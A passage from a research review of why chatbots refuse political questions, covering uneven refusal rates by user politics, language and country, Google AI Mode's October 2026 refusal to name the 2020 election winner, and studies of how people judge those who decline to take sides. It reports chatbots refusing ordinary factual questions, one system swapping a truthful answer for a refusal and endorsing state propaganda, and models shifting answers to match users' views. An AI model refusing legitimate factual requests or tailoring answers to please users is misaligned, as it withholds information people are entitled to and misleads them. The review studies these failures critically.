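Suppose a researcher scores every refusal as 5, the middle of the abortion scale. A chatbot that always refuses would then average 5. So would one that recommends the same compromise to everyone, and one that gives liberals an 8 and conservatives a 2, even though the last never gives a moderate answer.

Something similar happened with Grok. Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 took a position, it mostly agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals. The overall averages barely show this change. With refusals scored as 5, they were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. The change fits Elon Musk's public complaints about "woke"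 chatbots, though Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it.

Counting refusals only on the final question can also mislead. DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but both had already replied sympathetically while users were describing their views. DeepSeek had effectively taken a side before it declined to answer. In the last of these earlier replies, it averaged 2.9 with strong conservatives and 6.9 with strong liberals.

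Every system followed the user's taste on pizza. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is the developer's choice, not a lack of ability. The pizza result rules out inability, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the gaps. A developer can train a model to be careful about abortion without knowing that the training works less well with strongly conservative users.

### Leaders, languages and locations

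Some of the widest gaps in refusal rates are between the languages users write in. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, questioned ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They asked about Vladimir Putin's government and, for comparison, about the Russian opposition and American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when a Google search would have produced the information. Timoneda puts the refusal rate at 90 percent in Russian and 19 percent in English. This 71-point gap is large enough to detect with about ten questions per language.

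Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A Russian speaker could therefore learn very little about Putin from Bard and be misinformed about his opponents. Urman and Makhortykh add that Bard's behaviour broadly matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaks connected to the Russian technology company Yandex, came from the Russian authorities. A company that was merely nervous about Russian politics might avoid many of the same subjects, so the match does not show that Google was following the guidelines.

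Other studies find that models are often most likely to refuse requests about politics in their developer's home country. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3 percent of the 156,486 replies were refusals, but some companies' models refused much more often when the figure came from the company's own country. Dai and colleagues found the same pattern with DeepSeek, which often refused to repeat encyclopedia pages on subjects sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models did not.

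Noels and colleagues also looked for facts that a model had left out. They had another model check each description for mentions of crimes, human rights abuses and contributions to goals such as reducing poverty. They counted an omission when a reply left out something that a large enough share of all replies about that person mentioned. For example, a description of Stalin might leave out the accusations of genocide. This method can't detect omissions that most models share. Models that omitted a lot typically refused little, so a low refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a chatbot treats political figures evenly.

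The gap between countries in the Oversight Board's test varied just as much from model to model. The Board asked for critical flyers and poems about five places that punish criticism of the authorities and five that don't. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, so neither the user's language nor local law can explain the differences.

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
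|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

One Google model had a gap of 29 points and another had none, so a company-wide policy of protecting autocrats is unlikely. The reasons the models gave for refusing did not explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it couldn't make flyers against "any political figure, regardless of country" when the target was Turkey's president, but it made all five that the Board requested against Trump and all five against King Charles. When the Board asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems, the gap disappeared, with the models refusing 41 percent of requests for each group of countries.

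A user's location may also matter, although the evidence is harder to interpret. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models in 13 languages, connecting to the online models through 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics at a 74 percent higher rate for users in India than for users in Brazil. Because that figure is relative, the absolute difference could be small, such as seven moderated replies in 100 instead of four.

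Lipphardt and colleagues also define moderation very broadly, including evasive replies, long disclaimers and even false information. One of their examples is a reply that firmly disagreed with an insult to gay people. By this measure, moderation short of outright refusal affected 14.3 percent of replies in German and 24.9 percent in Zulu. They found the most moderation in Russia, but this may be mainly because OpenAI's and Google's models were not available there. The Russian figure comes from DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate in the study.

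### Is an unintended gap still bias?

A company accused of bias can reply that it never meant to favour anyone, and that its chatbot refuses one side more often because of uneven training data or rules meant to reduce risk. Some of the evidence supports this defence.

Models learn from text that governments have already censored. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship in the Chinese replies of every model it tested. Replies were more opinionated when the prompt used Traditional characters, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, than when it used the Simplified characters of mainland China. This difference is much more likely to come from different attitudes in the training text for each script than from companies writing a separate rule for each.

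A shortage of text in a language can also affect how often a chatbot answers. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) asked ChatGPT and Bing Chat to judge political claims in English, Russian and Ukrainian. It found that Bing Chat responded less often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English, and it links such gaps to how much material models have in each language.

Training data would also explain an odd result from the Oversight Board. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against the king of Cambodia, though Meta has no obvious reason to protect him. Much of the writing about criticising the king probably mentions the law against it, so a model could learn that such criticism is dangerous. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places even though its people can criticise their leaders freely, perhaps because so many writers treat Taiwan as a delicate subject.

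Other cases don't fit this explanation. In January 2026, the research group Policy Genome put seven questions about Russian propaganda claims to six chatbots, including Yandex's Alice. According to the European Leadership Network, Alice refused six of the seven questions in English. It answered all seven in Russian, but six of those answers endorsed the Kremlin's version. When the researchers asked about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, Alice wrote a truthful answer and the software then replaced it with a refusal, so the refusal wasn't caused by a lack of information. Euronews (2026) described this as self-censorship.

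Missing knowledge can't explain Dai and colleagues' results either, because they only asked each model to repeat text they had given it. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more of the pages related to Israel. The model or the software around it must have changed, although OpenAI may not have made the change with Israel in mind.

Yandex's head of AI products said that avoiding some questions was the safest course, because a bad answer could get the product banned (The Moscow Times, 2024). This explanation may well be sincere. But in Russia only the government can ban a chatbot, so a company that minimises its risk will end up refusing the questions that the government dislikes. Such a policy favours one side even if the people who wrote it have no political aim. The pressure is weaker in a democracy, where both sides can complain, but a company that reacts to complaints will still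 tend to protect whichever side complains more effectively.

Uneven data or an outdated list of candidates is a real answer to the charge that a company set out to help a party. The American results also count against any shared plan, since the gaps on abortion ran in both directions. But a harmless cause doesn't answer the charge that the product treats people unequally, because that charge is about the outcome. Studies of hiring use the same standard. An employer who calls back fewer Black applicants has treated them worse, whatever the reason. Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" without requiring that anyone intended it, because outsiders usually can't establish intent.

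The cause matters for what a company should do next. Amazon could close Alexa's gap in hours by adding a preset reply, while a gap that comes from training data may take new examples and another round of training. Either way, once the company knows about the gap, it has less of an excuse to say it was unintentional.

Companies may not notice on their own that refusals fall unevenly, and users are even less able to, since each sees only their own conversation. Timoneda proposes that developers publish four figures for each topic they test: the share of users who get an answer, how much that share depends on users' politics, how much the content of the answer depends on their politics, and what a refusal conveys to the user. The test scripts are public and cost little to run, so a company could repeat the test with every new version of its model.

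## What happens when a chatbot will not say who won an election?

Critics mostly call a chatbot unreliable or useless when it refuses to name the winner of any election, but they suspect the company of taking sides when it refuses for one election and answers for others. Chatbots have refused in both ways when asked about the 2020 US presidential election, which Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232 and which Donald Trump still falsely claims to have won. In June 2024, Gemini and Copilot would not name the winner of any election. In October 2026, Google's AI Mode named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but would not name Biden as the winner in 2020.

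### June 2024: no results for any election

PJ Media's *Google and Microsoft Chatbots Can't Answer 'Who Won the 2020 Election?'* reports that when WIRED asked Gemini who won in 2020, it gave a preset message about "still learning". Copilot said it couldn't respond to the topic and suggested Bing. Asking whether Biden had won made no difference. Neither chatbot would give the result of any other election, in the United States or abroad, including the first American election. ChatGPT, Llama and Claude named Biden and answered the other questions.

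The Washington Post ran a similar test that month. Digital Watch's *AI tools struggle with election questions, raising voter confusion concerns* reports that ChatGPT and Apple's Siri answered correctly, Gemini and Copilot refused, and Amazon's Alexa often failed to name Biden. Alexa had done worse in October 2023, when it repeated the false claim of a stolen election, according to the headline of the Star Tribune's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen*. A voice assistant gives one answer instead of a page of links, so its users have little chance of noticing a mistake. Google and Microsoft wanted to avoid this sort of error.

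Google said that Gemini avoided all election results worldwide, The Decoder reported. Microsoft planned to send some election questions to search. Both are broad filters, and neither is a reason to refuse to say who won the 2020 election. That result could not go out of date, and three rival chatbots got it right.

Most of the criticism was about competence. PJ Media, a conservative site, decided that the companies hadn't mastered the technology, rather than that they were trying not to offend anyone, though it suspected that designers' biases affected chatbots in other ways. The Decoder thought the companies were right to lack confidence in their products. Correctiv (2024), a German investigative newsroom, had complained in May that Gemini wouldn't answer the simplest questions, and concluded that chatbots were not a reliable source of political information.

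Some users were angrier. A post in PRIVACY Forum's *Google AI won't say who is President of the U.S* (2024) pointed out that Gemini would not name the president but had plenty of information about Silly Putty, and called this "Beyond shameful." Even this post complained about a useless product and did not accuse Google of helping a party.

Copilot refused less consistently than WIRED's test suggested. Miles (2024) replied "Not here" to the news on an Australian mailing list, in *Google and Microsoft AI and political elections*, and pasted a Copilot answer that named Biden. In a September reply recorded on a San Diego State University web page, Copilot also rejected the claim that the election was stolen. Gemini refused to answer the same question. This fits the audits, which found that Gemini's filter blocked almost everything and Copilot's was erratic.

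### October 2026: only one presidential election

On 27 October 2026, a week before the midterms, a Bluesky user posted a screenshot of Google's AI refusing to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, whose next race is in 2028, was up for re-election. Minutes later, the same user posted a screenshot of it refusing to name the winner of the 2020 election. Molloy (2026) traces the episode from these two posts in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*

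The next day, other people repeated the test. The writer Charles C. Mann asked AI Mode the same question about the 2020 and 2024 elections, about a minute apart. Bickerton reported that it named Trump and cited CNN for 2024, but referred Mann to the Federal Election Commission for 2020. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI declines to say who won 2020 presidential election* reported that follow-up questions produced similar answers.

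Molloy asked AI Mode yes-or-no questions. It answered that Trump had won in 2016 and that Hillary Clinton had not. When Molloy asked whether Biden had won in 2020, it told Molloy to look up the result, and it did the same when asked whether Trump had won. So it did not confirm Biden's victory, but it did not endorse Trump's claim to have won either.

The refusal was also limited to one product and, apparently, one country. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, got the correct winner and vote totals from the Gemini app. Reporters at Ars Technica and Fast Company tested different locations using VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else. According to Molloy, Ars Technica got direct answers through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. Fast Company's Sarah Fielding, who was in Britain, was told Biden won until she switched to an American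 connection.

Soon after 1 p.m. on 28 October, Google's news account conceded on Bluesky that the answer "isn't the most helpful response on Search." Later that day, the company blamed a "technical gap". The fix seems to have reached people at different times. Bode (2026) saw AI Mode name Biden while still writing *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election*, but The A.V. Club reported late that afternoon that the problem remained. Molloy got Biden's name at 6:35 p.m., and Newsweek got it the next morning.

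### Was it a technical fault or a favour to Trump?

Google's systems check recent and older election results against different records, and the company said this difference affected answers about the 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races. Molloy's best guess is that the check failed and AI Mode defaulted to sending users to official sources.

That would make sense if 2020 and 2022 were too old for one set of records and too new for the other. It would also explain the first screenshot, since Murkowski last ran in 2022. The answers abroad, which Google didn't address, are harder to explain. Perhaps Google ran the check only for American users, for whom it had announced new election tools in September. But a rule written to avoid offending Trump's supporters at home would also have produced different answers in the United States and abroad.

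| What people observed | If the records had a gap | If Google wanted to please Trump |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode refused for 2020 but answered for 2016 and 2024 | Expected, if 2020 fell in the gap | Expected |
| It also had trouble with a question about Murkowski | Expected | Unexplained |
| The Gemini app named Biden | Expected, if the app used a different check | Surprising |
| AI Mode answered users abroad | Possible, if the check ran only in the US | Possible, if the rule applied only in the US |
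| The refusals stopped within a day of the first post | Expected | Possible, if Google backed down |

The evidence in the table slightly favours a fault over a deliberate choice. Bode thought the refusal was probably an "active choice", reasoning that AI Mode could answer questions about every other election, but did not rule out a mistake. The Murkowski screenshot and Google's statement about 2022 are both evidence against that premise.

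What made a mistake hard to believe was that it had affected the one recent presidential result that Trump disputes. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations, shows how much that coincidence is worth:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid R)}{P(\text{favour} \mid R)} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{favour})} \times \frac{P(R \mid \text{fault})}{P(R \mid \text{favour})}$$

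Here $R$ is a refusal to say who won in 2020 but not in any other recent presidential election. If we assume for illustration that a fault was equally likely to affect any one of the last five elections, so that $P(R \mid \text{fault}) = 1/5$, and that a favour to Trump would certainly have affected 2020, then observing $R$ multiplies the odds of a favour over a fault by five.

Someone who had thought a fault ten times as likely as a favour should still think it twice as likely, but someone who had thought it only twice as likely should now think a favour more likely, by odds of five to two. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about the same screenshots because they started with different opinions of Google. If the gap lay between recent and historical records, the chance of a fault affecting 2020 was higher than one in five, and the coincidence is weaker evidence.

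Google could settle the question by showing when the refusals began and what caused them, but it did not answer Molloy's questions, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. The starting date is uncertain because the first screenshot shows only when somebody noticed the refusals.

A government chatbot had caused a similar argument a month earlier. America.gov, which the Trump administration launched in September 2026, runs on Gemini and Grok. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that it named Biden as the winner one day and refused to answer the next morning, saying that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results." A colleague in Arkansas still got Biden's name, and Lotz was getting it again by the time the article appeared.

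David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that this could have harmless causes. The question might be close to a model's threshold for being too political, so whether it answers could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle the question differently, or the site might be reusing stored answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the chatbot's restrictions could also reflect what the president wants. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right without details of how the site works.

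America.gov's refusal message treated an election result as an opinion. A model that makes this mistake will refuse to answer factual political questions as though they were contested, whether or not anyone told it to protect the president.

### Why people suspected Google

By October 2026, critics had several reasons to suspect Google of favoring Trump. It had given $1 million to his inauguration, and its subsidiary YouTube had paid $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit he had brought. At a rally in Kentucky that month, Trump said of the company, "Now, they kiss my ass." Google Maps had also begun showing American users his new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario, though Google says it only follows the federal database of place names.

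International Business Times UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'* (2026) noted that the refusal came 11 days after the remark in its headline. This timing suggests a connection, but it is based on when people discovered the refusal, and AI Mode may have been refusing the question before the rally.

Many of the posts also speculated about motive. Daniel Pearson, an editorial writer at The Philadelphia Inquirer, asked whether Gemini was trying to win a Republican primary. The writer Zeke Hausfather said that Google had "specifically prevented" its AI from naming the winner. Molloy reports that Mediaite opened its story by asking whether the chatbot wanted a job in Trump's administration. The A.V. Club was less certain. It called the refusal a "puzzling glitch" but found it suspicious that AI Mode had no trouble answering about 2024. Molloy listed Google's payments to Trump but advised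 readers not to jump to conclusions.

These reactions come from people who cared enough to post or write about the refusal. Users who didn't mind it and simply clicked on the link to the Federal Election Commission left no public trace, so the reactions show which accusations a refusal can provoke, but not how many users believed them.

### Did refusing every election avoid the charge of bias?

| | Gemini and Copilot, June 2024 | AI Mode, October 2026 |
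|---|---|---|
| Which results it refused | All elections in WIRED's test | 2020 presidential election and, according to Google, 2022 Senate races |
| Reply about 2016 | Refusal | Trump won |
| Where it sent users | The company's own search engine | The Federal Election Commission or National Archives |
| Company's explanation | Caution while the technology improved | A technical gap |
| Main complaint | The chatbot is unreliable or useless | Google is helping Trump |

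In 2026, anyone could change one digit of the election year in the question and compare the replies. Because the company, product and user stayed the same, the difference seemed to be related to the 2020 election itself. A Gemini user who tried this in 2024 would have received another refusal, with no sign that Google was protecting either party.

But if a chatbot refuses questions about every election, people can still compare it with other companies' chatbots, even though they can't compare how it treats different elections. In January 2025, NewsBusters accused Google of defying Trump because Gemini refused to discuss his inauguration, and praised ChatGPT and Grok for "seemingly refusing to politicize" the occasion. It made this accusation even though it quoted Gemini's statement that it couldn't answer questions about "elections and political figures", which was evidence of a general rule.

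Such a comparison is harder when competitors are cautious too, and a company has more to explain if it is the only one refusing. On election day, Fortune (2024) called Gemini's refusal "friendly but unproductive", but found that ChatGPT Search was also sending people elsewhere when they asked about recent polling results.

Another, less obvious objection to refusing questions about every election is that it can help one side more than the other. Withholding the 2012 result hardly helps either party because nobody seriously disputes it, but withholding the 2020 result leaves one side's false claim of a stolen election unanswered. Gemini applied the same rule to both parties when it declined to say whether the 2020 election was stolen, but the people spreading that claim had more to gain from the refusal. The practical effect was probably small, because most Americans already knew the official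 result or had made up their minds about it.

The two episodes can't show how much of the difference in reactions came from the refusals themselves. Biden was president in June 2024, so Google was unlikely to win favor with the White House by refusing to say he had won. By October 2026, Trump was president and had boasted about his influence over the company. The selective refusal might have caused less suspicion in 2024, and the refusal to discuss any election might have caused more in 2026.

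Another case of selective refusal has the same problem. In October 2025, with Trump in office, Dataconomy (2025) reported that Google offered no AI summary for a search about whether Trump showed signs of dementia, but treated similar searches about Biden and Barack Obama differently. The Improve the News Foundation offered two interpretations, that Google's safeguards for sensitive topics were working as designed and that Google was deliberately censoring criticism of Trump. Caution is easier to justify here because dementia is a much more delicate subject than an election result, but the same justification would apply to searches about Biden.

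Gemini's critics in January 2025 thought Google was hostile to Trump, while AI Mode's critics in October 2026 thought the company was courting him. Some of them may have inferred a hidden opinion from silence, as people sometimes do when someone declines to take a side. But they also pointed to comparisons, the first group between Gemini and its competitors, and the second between AI Mode's own answers.

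## How do people judge someone who declines to take a side?

People tend to distrust someone who declines to take a side on a contentious issue, often more than they distrust someone who openly disagrees with them, because they suspect the person of hiding an opinion. They distrust the person less when he or she seems to have no opinion or nothing to gain by hiding one. In one study, participants thought almost as well of a colleague who opted out of a political conversation as of one who agreed with them. Nearly all of this evidence is about people, so it applies to chatbots only if users suspect a chatbot or its maker of similar motives.

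### Inferring a hidden opinion

The main evidence comes from Silver and Shaw (2022), *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires*, which reports eleven experiments with 4,383 participants. Silver and Shaw propose that listeners consider a speaker's incentives. Someone who agrees with the people around them can say so honestly and be liked for it, so listeners infer that a person who says nothing probably disagrees. Silver and Shaw call this inference concealed opposition.

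In Experiment 1a, 301 people each read one of three short stories in which someone asks a public figure for an opinion. A county judge is asked about abortion, a businessman about football players who kneel during the national anthem, and an elected representative about Confederate statues. Each replies that the issue is very complex and that they can't take a side at this time. The researchers randomly varied whether the audience in the story was mostly liberal or mostly conservative. Participants then guessed the speaker's private view on a scale from -3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative).

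Although the speakers used the same words each time, participants guessed that they disagreed with their audience. The average guess was +1.11 (leaning conservative) when the audience was liberal and -0.89 (leaning liberal) when it was conservative, about a third of the way from neutral to the strongest opposing view. This happened in all three stories. Results were similar in Experiment 1b, which had 430 participants and used less public settings, including a family barbecue where a cousin didn't want to talk about mask rules.

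The effect was weaker when the speaker was a real person. Silver and Shaw showed 187 participants a news clip in which the owner of the Kansas City Chiefs avoids a question about kneeling. Guesses about his views differed by only 0.28 points between the two audiences, which was not quite statistically significant. Silver and Shaw suggest that participants already assumed a rich team owner was conservative. If so, a speaker's reputation can matter as much as the audience.

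Bayes' rule shows when the inference is reasonable. Let $D$ mean that the speaker disagrees with the audience, $A$ that they agree, and $S$ that they stay out of it. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(A \mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid A)}.$$

In a follow-up survey, 62.8 percent of 495 participants said they would stay out of it if coworkers they disagreed with asked for their opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of people who agreed with their coworkers would also stay out of it. People who disagreed would then be about three times as likely to decline, so a listener who began with even odds should think disagreement about three times as likely as agreement. But if a rule makes everyone decline, a listener can't learn anything about the speaker's view from the refusal.

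### What staying out of it costs

In Experiment 3, a businessman considering a run for office either said he couldn't take a side on kneeling or openly disagreed with his audience about it. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust in him averaged 3.48 when he took no side and 5.39 when he disagreed. Even participants who shared the audience's view trusted him more when he disagreed (5.01 against 3.25), though they were not clearly more willing to vote for him.

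Experiment 4a tested whether distrust affects behaviour when money is involved. Each of 600 participants told an anonymous partner whether they thought ordinary citizens should be allowed to own guns, and saw the partner's response. They then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both cheat.

| Partner's response | Average trust (1 to 7) | Participants who cooperated |
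|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 5.27 | 90.1% |
| Disagreed | 5.07 | 72.7% |
| Declined to take a side | 4.20 | 70.5% |

Participants put much more trust in partners who disagreed with them than in partners who declined to take a side, but cooperated with both about equally often. Silver and Shaw suspect that people dislike their opponents and distrust those who decline, and that either feeling reduces cooperation. In Experiment 4b, where 402 participants had to choose between the two kinds of partner, 61.2 percent chose the one who disagreed. Declining therefore put partners at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the trust ratings alone would suggest.

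### When the distrust shrinks

People judge someone who declines to take a side more favorably when that person gives a reason. In Experiment 5, 548 participants imagined a new acquaintance joining a conversation about gun control among friends who shared the participant's view. The acquaintance either disagreed or declined to take a side, with or without a reason.

| Acquaintance's reply | Inferred opposition (-3 to +3) | Trust (1 to 7) | Perceived competence (1 to 7) |
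|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees openly | 1.52 | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Declines without a reason | 0.81 | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| Tries not to discuss politics with friends | 0.78 | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Sees good arguments on both sides | 0.27 | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| Doesn't know enough | 0.23 | 5.04 | 2.79 |

Claiming ignorance recovered most of the lost trust but made the acquaintance seem much less competent. Seeing good arguments on both sides worked well for both trust and competence. However, *New psychology research reveals the surprising cost of political ambivalence* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which people who expressed mixed feelings about policies seemed less likeable, warm and competent.

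In the follow-up survey, 74.7 percent of respondents thought that simply saying they would rather stay out of it would win more trust than giving a deeper explanation.

Silver and Shaw also tested whether distrust depends on the speaker having an image to protect. In Experiment 6a, a judge told an interviewer that he wasn't sure what he thought about gun control. When the judge was about to retire rather than seek re-election, participants no longer inferred that he opposed their view, and trust rose from 3.19 to 3.86. Trust was still below the middle of the scale, so some distrust remained even without the incentive to protect his image.

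Evidence that a candidate really held a middle view worked better. In Experiment 6b, a candidate declined to take a side on border security, and some participants also learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral. Learning this raised trust in her from 3.04 to 5.02, close to the 5.21 she received when she opposed her audience. Participants were also more willing to vote for her than when she opposed her audience. Politicians can rarely give voters such convincing evidence of what they say in private.

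Silver and Shaw suspect that people also forgive neutrality in judges and journalists, whose jobs require it. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because the story about a judge in Experiment 1a produced the largest effect of the three, though it was also the only one about abortion.

### Claiming to be neutral

Saying "I'm neutral" is different from declining to answer, because it states a position. Ruttan, Adams and DeCelles examined claims of neutrality in another set of eleven studies, in *Indifferent or Impartial?*. People often say they are neutral when they aren't. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral*, 59 percent of participants said they would express neutrality about affirmative action in a conversation at work, but only 23 percent were privately neutral. Most of about 100 public relations professionals also said they would advise a client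 to be neutral about safe injection sites in an interview.

*Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes a study in which 605 people imagined asking dinner guests about a proposed injection site. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the morality of a neutral guest at 4.28, about the same as a guest who disagreed with them (4.23) and well below one who agreed (5.23). They also considered the neutral guest less honest than the one who disagreed.

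The penalty varied with the topic and the apparent motive. In a supplementary experiment, participants thought no worse of an acquaintance who was neutral about online courses, which few people regard as a moral issue. In another, with 1,500 participants, a neutral colleague seemed more moral than one who disagreed, but not when participants learned that the neutral colleague wanted to impress the boss. This result fits Silver and Shaw's argument about motives.

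Some people prefer neutral opinions, as Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues report in *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality*. These people tend to think better of others who are neutral, one of the researchers explains in Emory Business' *The Hidden Costs of Staying Neutral*.

Ruttan and colleagues doubt that their results are explained by participants suspecting the neutral person of hidden disagreement with them. On average, participants guessed that the person's private view was close to neutral, and the moral penalty remained after the researchers controlled for these guesses. But participants guessed on a scale from "against" a policy to "in favour" of it. If liberals suspect a neutral person of being conservative and conservatives suspect the reverse, their guesses can average out to neutral. Silver and Shaw avoided this problem by measuring how far each guess was from the participant's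 own view. Ruttan and colleagues' supplement doesn't describe doing this.

In one of the supplementary experiments, participants even seemed to take neutrality as concealed opposition. In April 2021, people with hiring experience read a job application to a grocery chain in which the applicant marked "neutral" about getting the COVID-19 vaccine. Most participants favoured the vaccine, and on average they guessed that the applicant was slightly against it.

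### Why did opting out work better in one study?

Ruttan and colleagues also asked participants to rate a coworker who opted out of a conversation about immigration. Participants rated this coworker's trustworthiness at 5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.71 for one who agreed with them, 4.50 for one who disagreed and 4.38 for one who claimed to be neutral. This seems to contradict Silver and Shaw, whose participants trusted open opponents more than people who declined to take a side.

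The rating scales can't explain the difference, since both teams asked about trustworthiness and honesty and the colleague who opted out was rated well on both. Participants also didn't believe that this colleague had less to hide, as they guessed nearly the same private view for this colleague as for the one who claimed neutrality.

Wording may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. The supplement to Ruttan and colleagues' study does not quote the colleague who opts out, but the closest reply in Silver and Shaw's experiments is probably that of the acquaintance who tries not to discuss politics with friends. Giving this reason raised trust by about a third of a point, but participants still trusted the acquaintance less than an open opponent. In Ruttan and colleagues' study, opting out was rated nearly a full point higher than disagreeing.

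The setting probably matters more. Many people think politics doesn't belong at work, so a colleague who opts out can seem professional, while a friend who does the same may seem evasive. Rotman Insights Hub cautions that opting out may be appropriate only in certain situations, such as the workplace. Silver and Shaw included one workplace story, about a professor at a department meeting, and participants still inferred opposition, but that experiment didn't measure trust.

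Another difference in setting is that Silver and Shaw's speakers usually knew what their audience believed. This makes declining look convenient and open disagreement look brave, which could explain why their participants trusted opponents almost as much as allies, while participants in the immigration study trusted opponents much less than allies. Neither team varied the wording and the setting separately, so it is still a guess that the setting matters. An experiment could test this by having a colleague and a friend decline in the same words, with and without an audience whose views they know.

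### Does this apply to chatbots?

Findings about companies are more mixed than findings about individuals. ScienceBlog describes a study in which companies generally improved their image by explicitly saying they were politically neutral. In *Taking a Stand*, consumers preferred silence from companies that said they adapted to the market, but found it hypocritical from companies that said they followed their values. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When does corporate silence backfire*, Wry and Bruno found that people criticise a silent company most when they expect it to speak and think it has a responsibility to do so.

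For a chatbot's refusal to suggest concealed opposition, the user has to believe three things:

1. The company, or the chatbot itself, has motives.
2. It has an audience to please.
3. It could have answered but chose not to.

The evidence on motives conflicts. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* argues that people react less strongly to unfair algorithms because they don't think machines are motivated by prejudice. But Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found the opposite in four studies with 1,252 participants. People may also blame an algorithm's makers. In one experiment, a sexist hiring algorithm caused more outrage when its programmers were men at a company known for sexism. Users seem to take possible political bias in chatbots seriously, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive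 Abilities* (2026) found that suspicion of bias made a chatbot less persuasive.

The audience is a weaker point of comparison. A chatbot company has customers on both sides, and the chatbot often doesn't know which side a user is on. Silver and Shaw expect people to suspect concealment even when an audience is mixed, but to have trouble telling which view the speaker is hiding. With a chatbot, they could guess from the company's reputation. A conservative who already thinks that chatbots lean left may assume that a refusal hides a liberal opinion.

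The wording of a refusal affects whether it looks like a choice. Gemini's "I'm still learning" message presented the refusal as a lack of ability, as with the acquaintance who didn't know enough about guns. That should reduce suspicion but also make the chatbot look less competent, which fits the complaints about Gemini in June 2024. A general rule should also reduce suspicion, because it produces the same refusal whatever the company thinks, but only if users know about it.

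Trust may also work differently with chatbots. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a balanced chatbot more than one that opposed their view.

No experiment measured these three beliefs in people whom chatbots refused to answer in 2024, so the table is inferred from what the companies said and how their chatbots replied.

| Refusal in 2024 | Did users have reason to suspect a motive? | Was there an audience to please? | Did it look like a choice? | Was concealed opposition likely? |
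|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on how to register to vote | Only caution about errors | No, since the question has no sides | Not from the message | No |
| Gemini and Copilot on who won any election | Mostly caution | Both parties | Only to users who knew of the policy | Unlikely |
| Gemini on the attempt to assassinate Trump | Yes, for those who already distrusted Google | Unclear | Yes, since the message named off-limits subjects | Possible among Trump's supporters |
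| Gemini on Modi, from March | Yes, after a minister's complaint | The Indian government | Yes, since Gemini had answered in February | Likely among users who knew of the dispute |
| Alexa on reasons to vote for Trump | Yes | Unclear | Yes, since Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris | Users could suspect open favouritism instead |

The refusals about Modi best illustrate how declining to answer can look like hiding an opinion. After the dispute over Gemini's February answer on whether he was a fascist, a Modi supporter who got a refusal could easily conclude that the answer hadn't changed and Google was now hiding it. Most users wouldn't have known that Google had already planned the restrictions.

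## How do users judge a chatbot that refuses?

Most users dislike refusals. In one large experiment, participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. Users find a refusal more acceptable when it includes a reason or some useful information. But nearly all of this research left out politics, so it doesn't show whether users see refusals as partisan.

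### Are people happier with a false answer?

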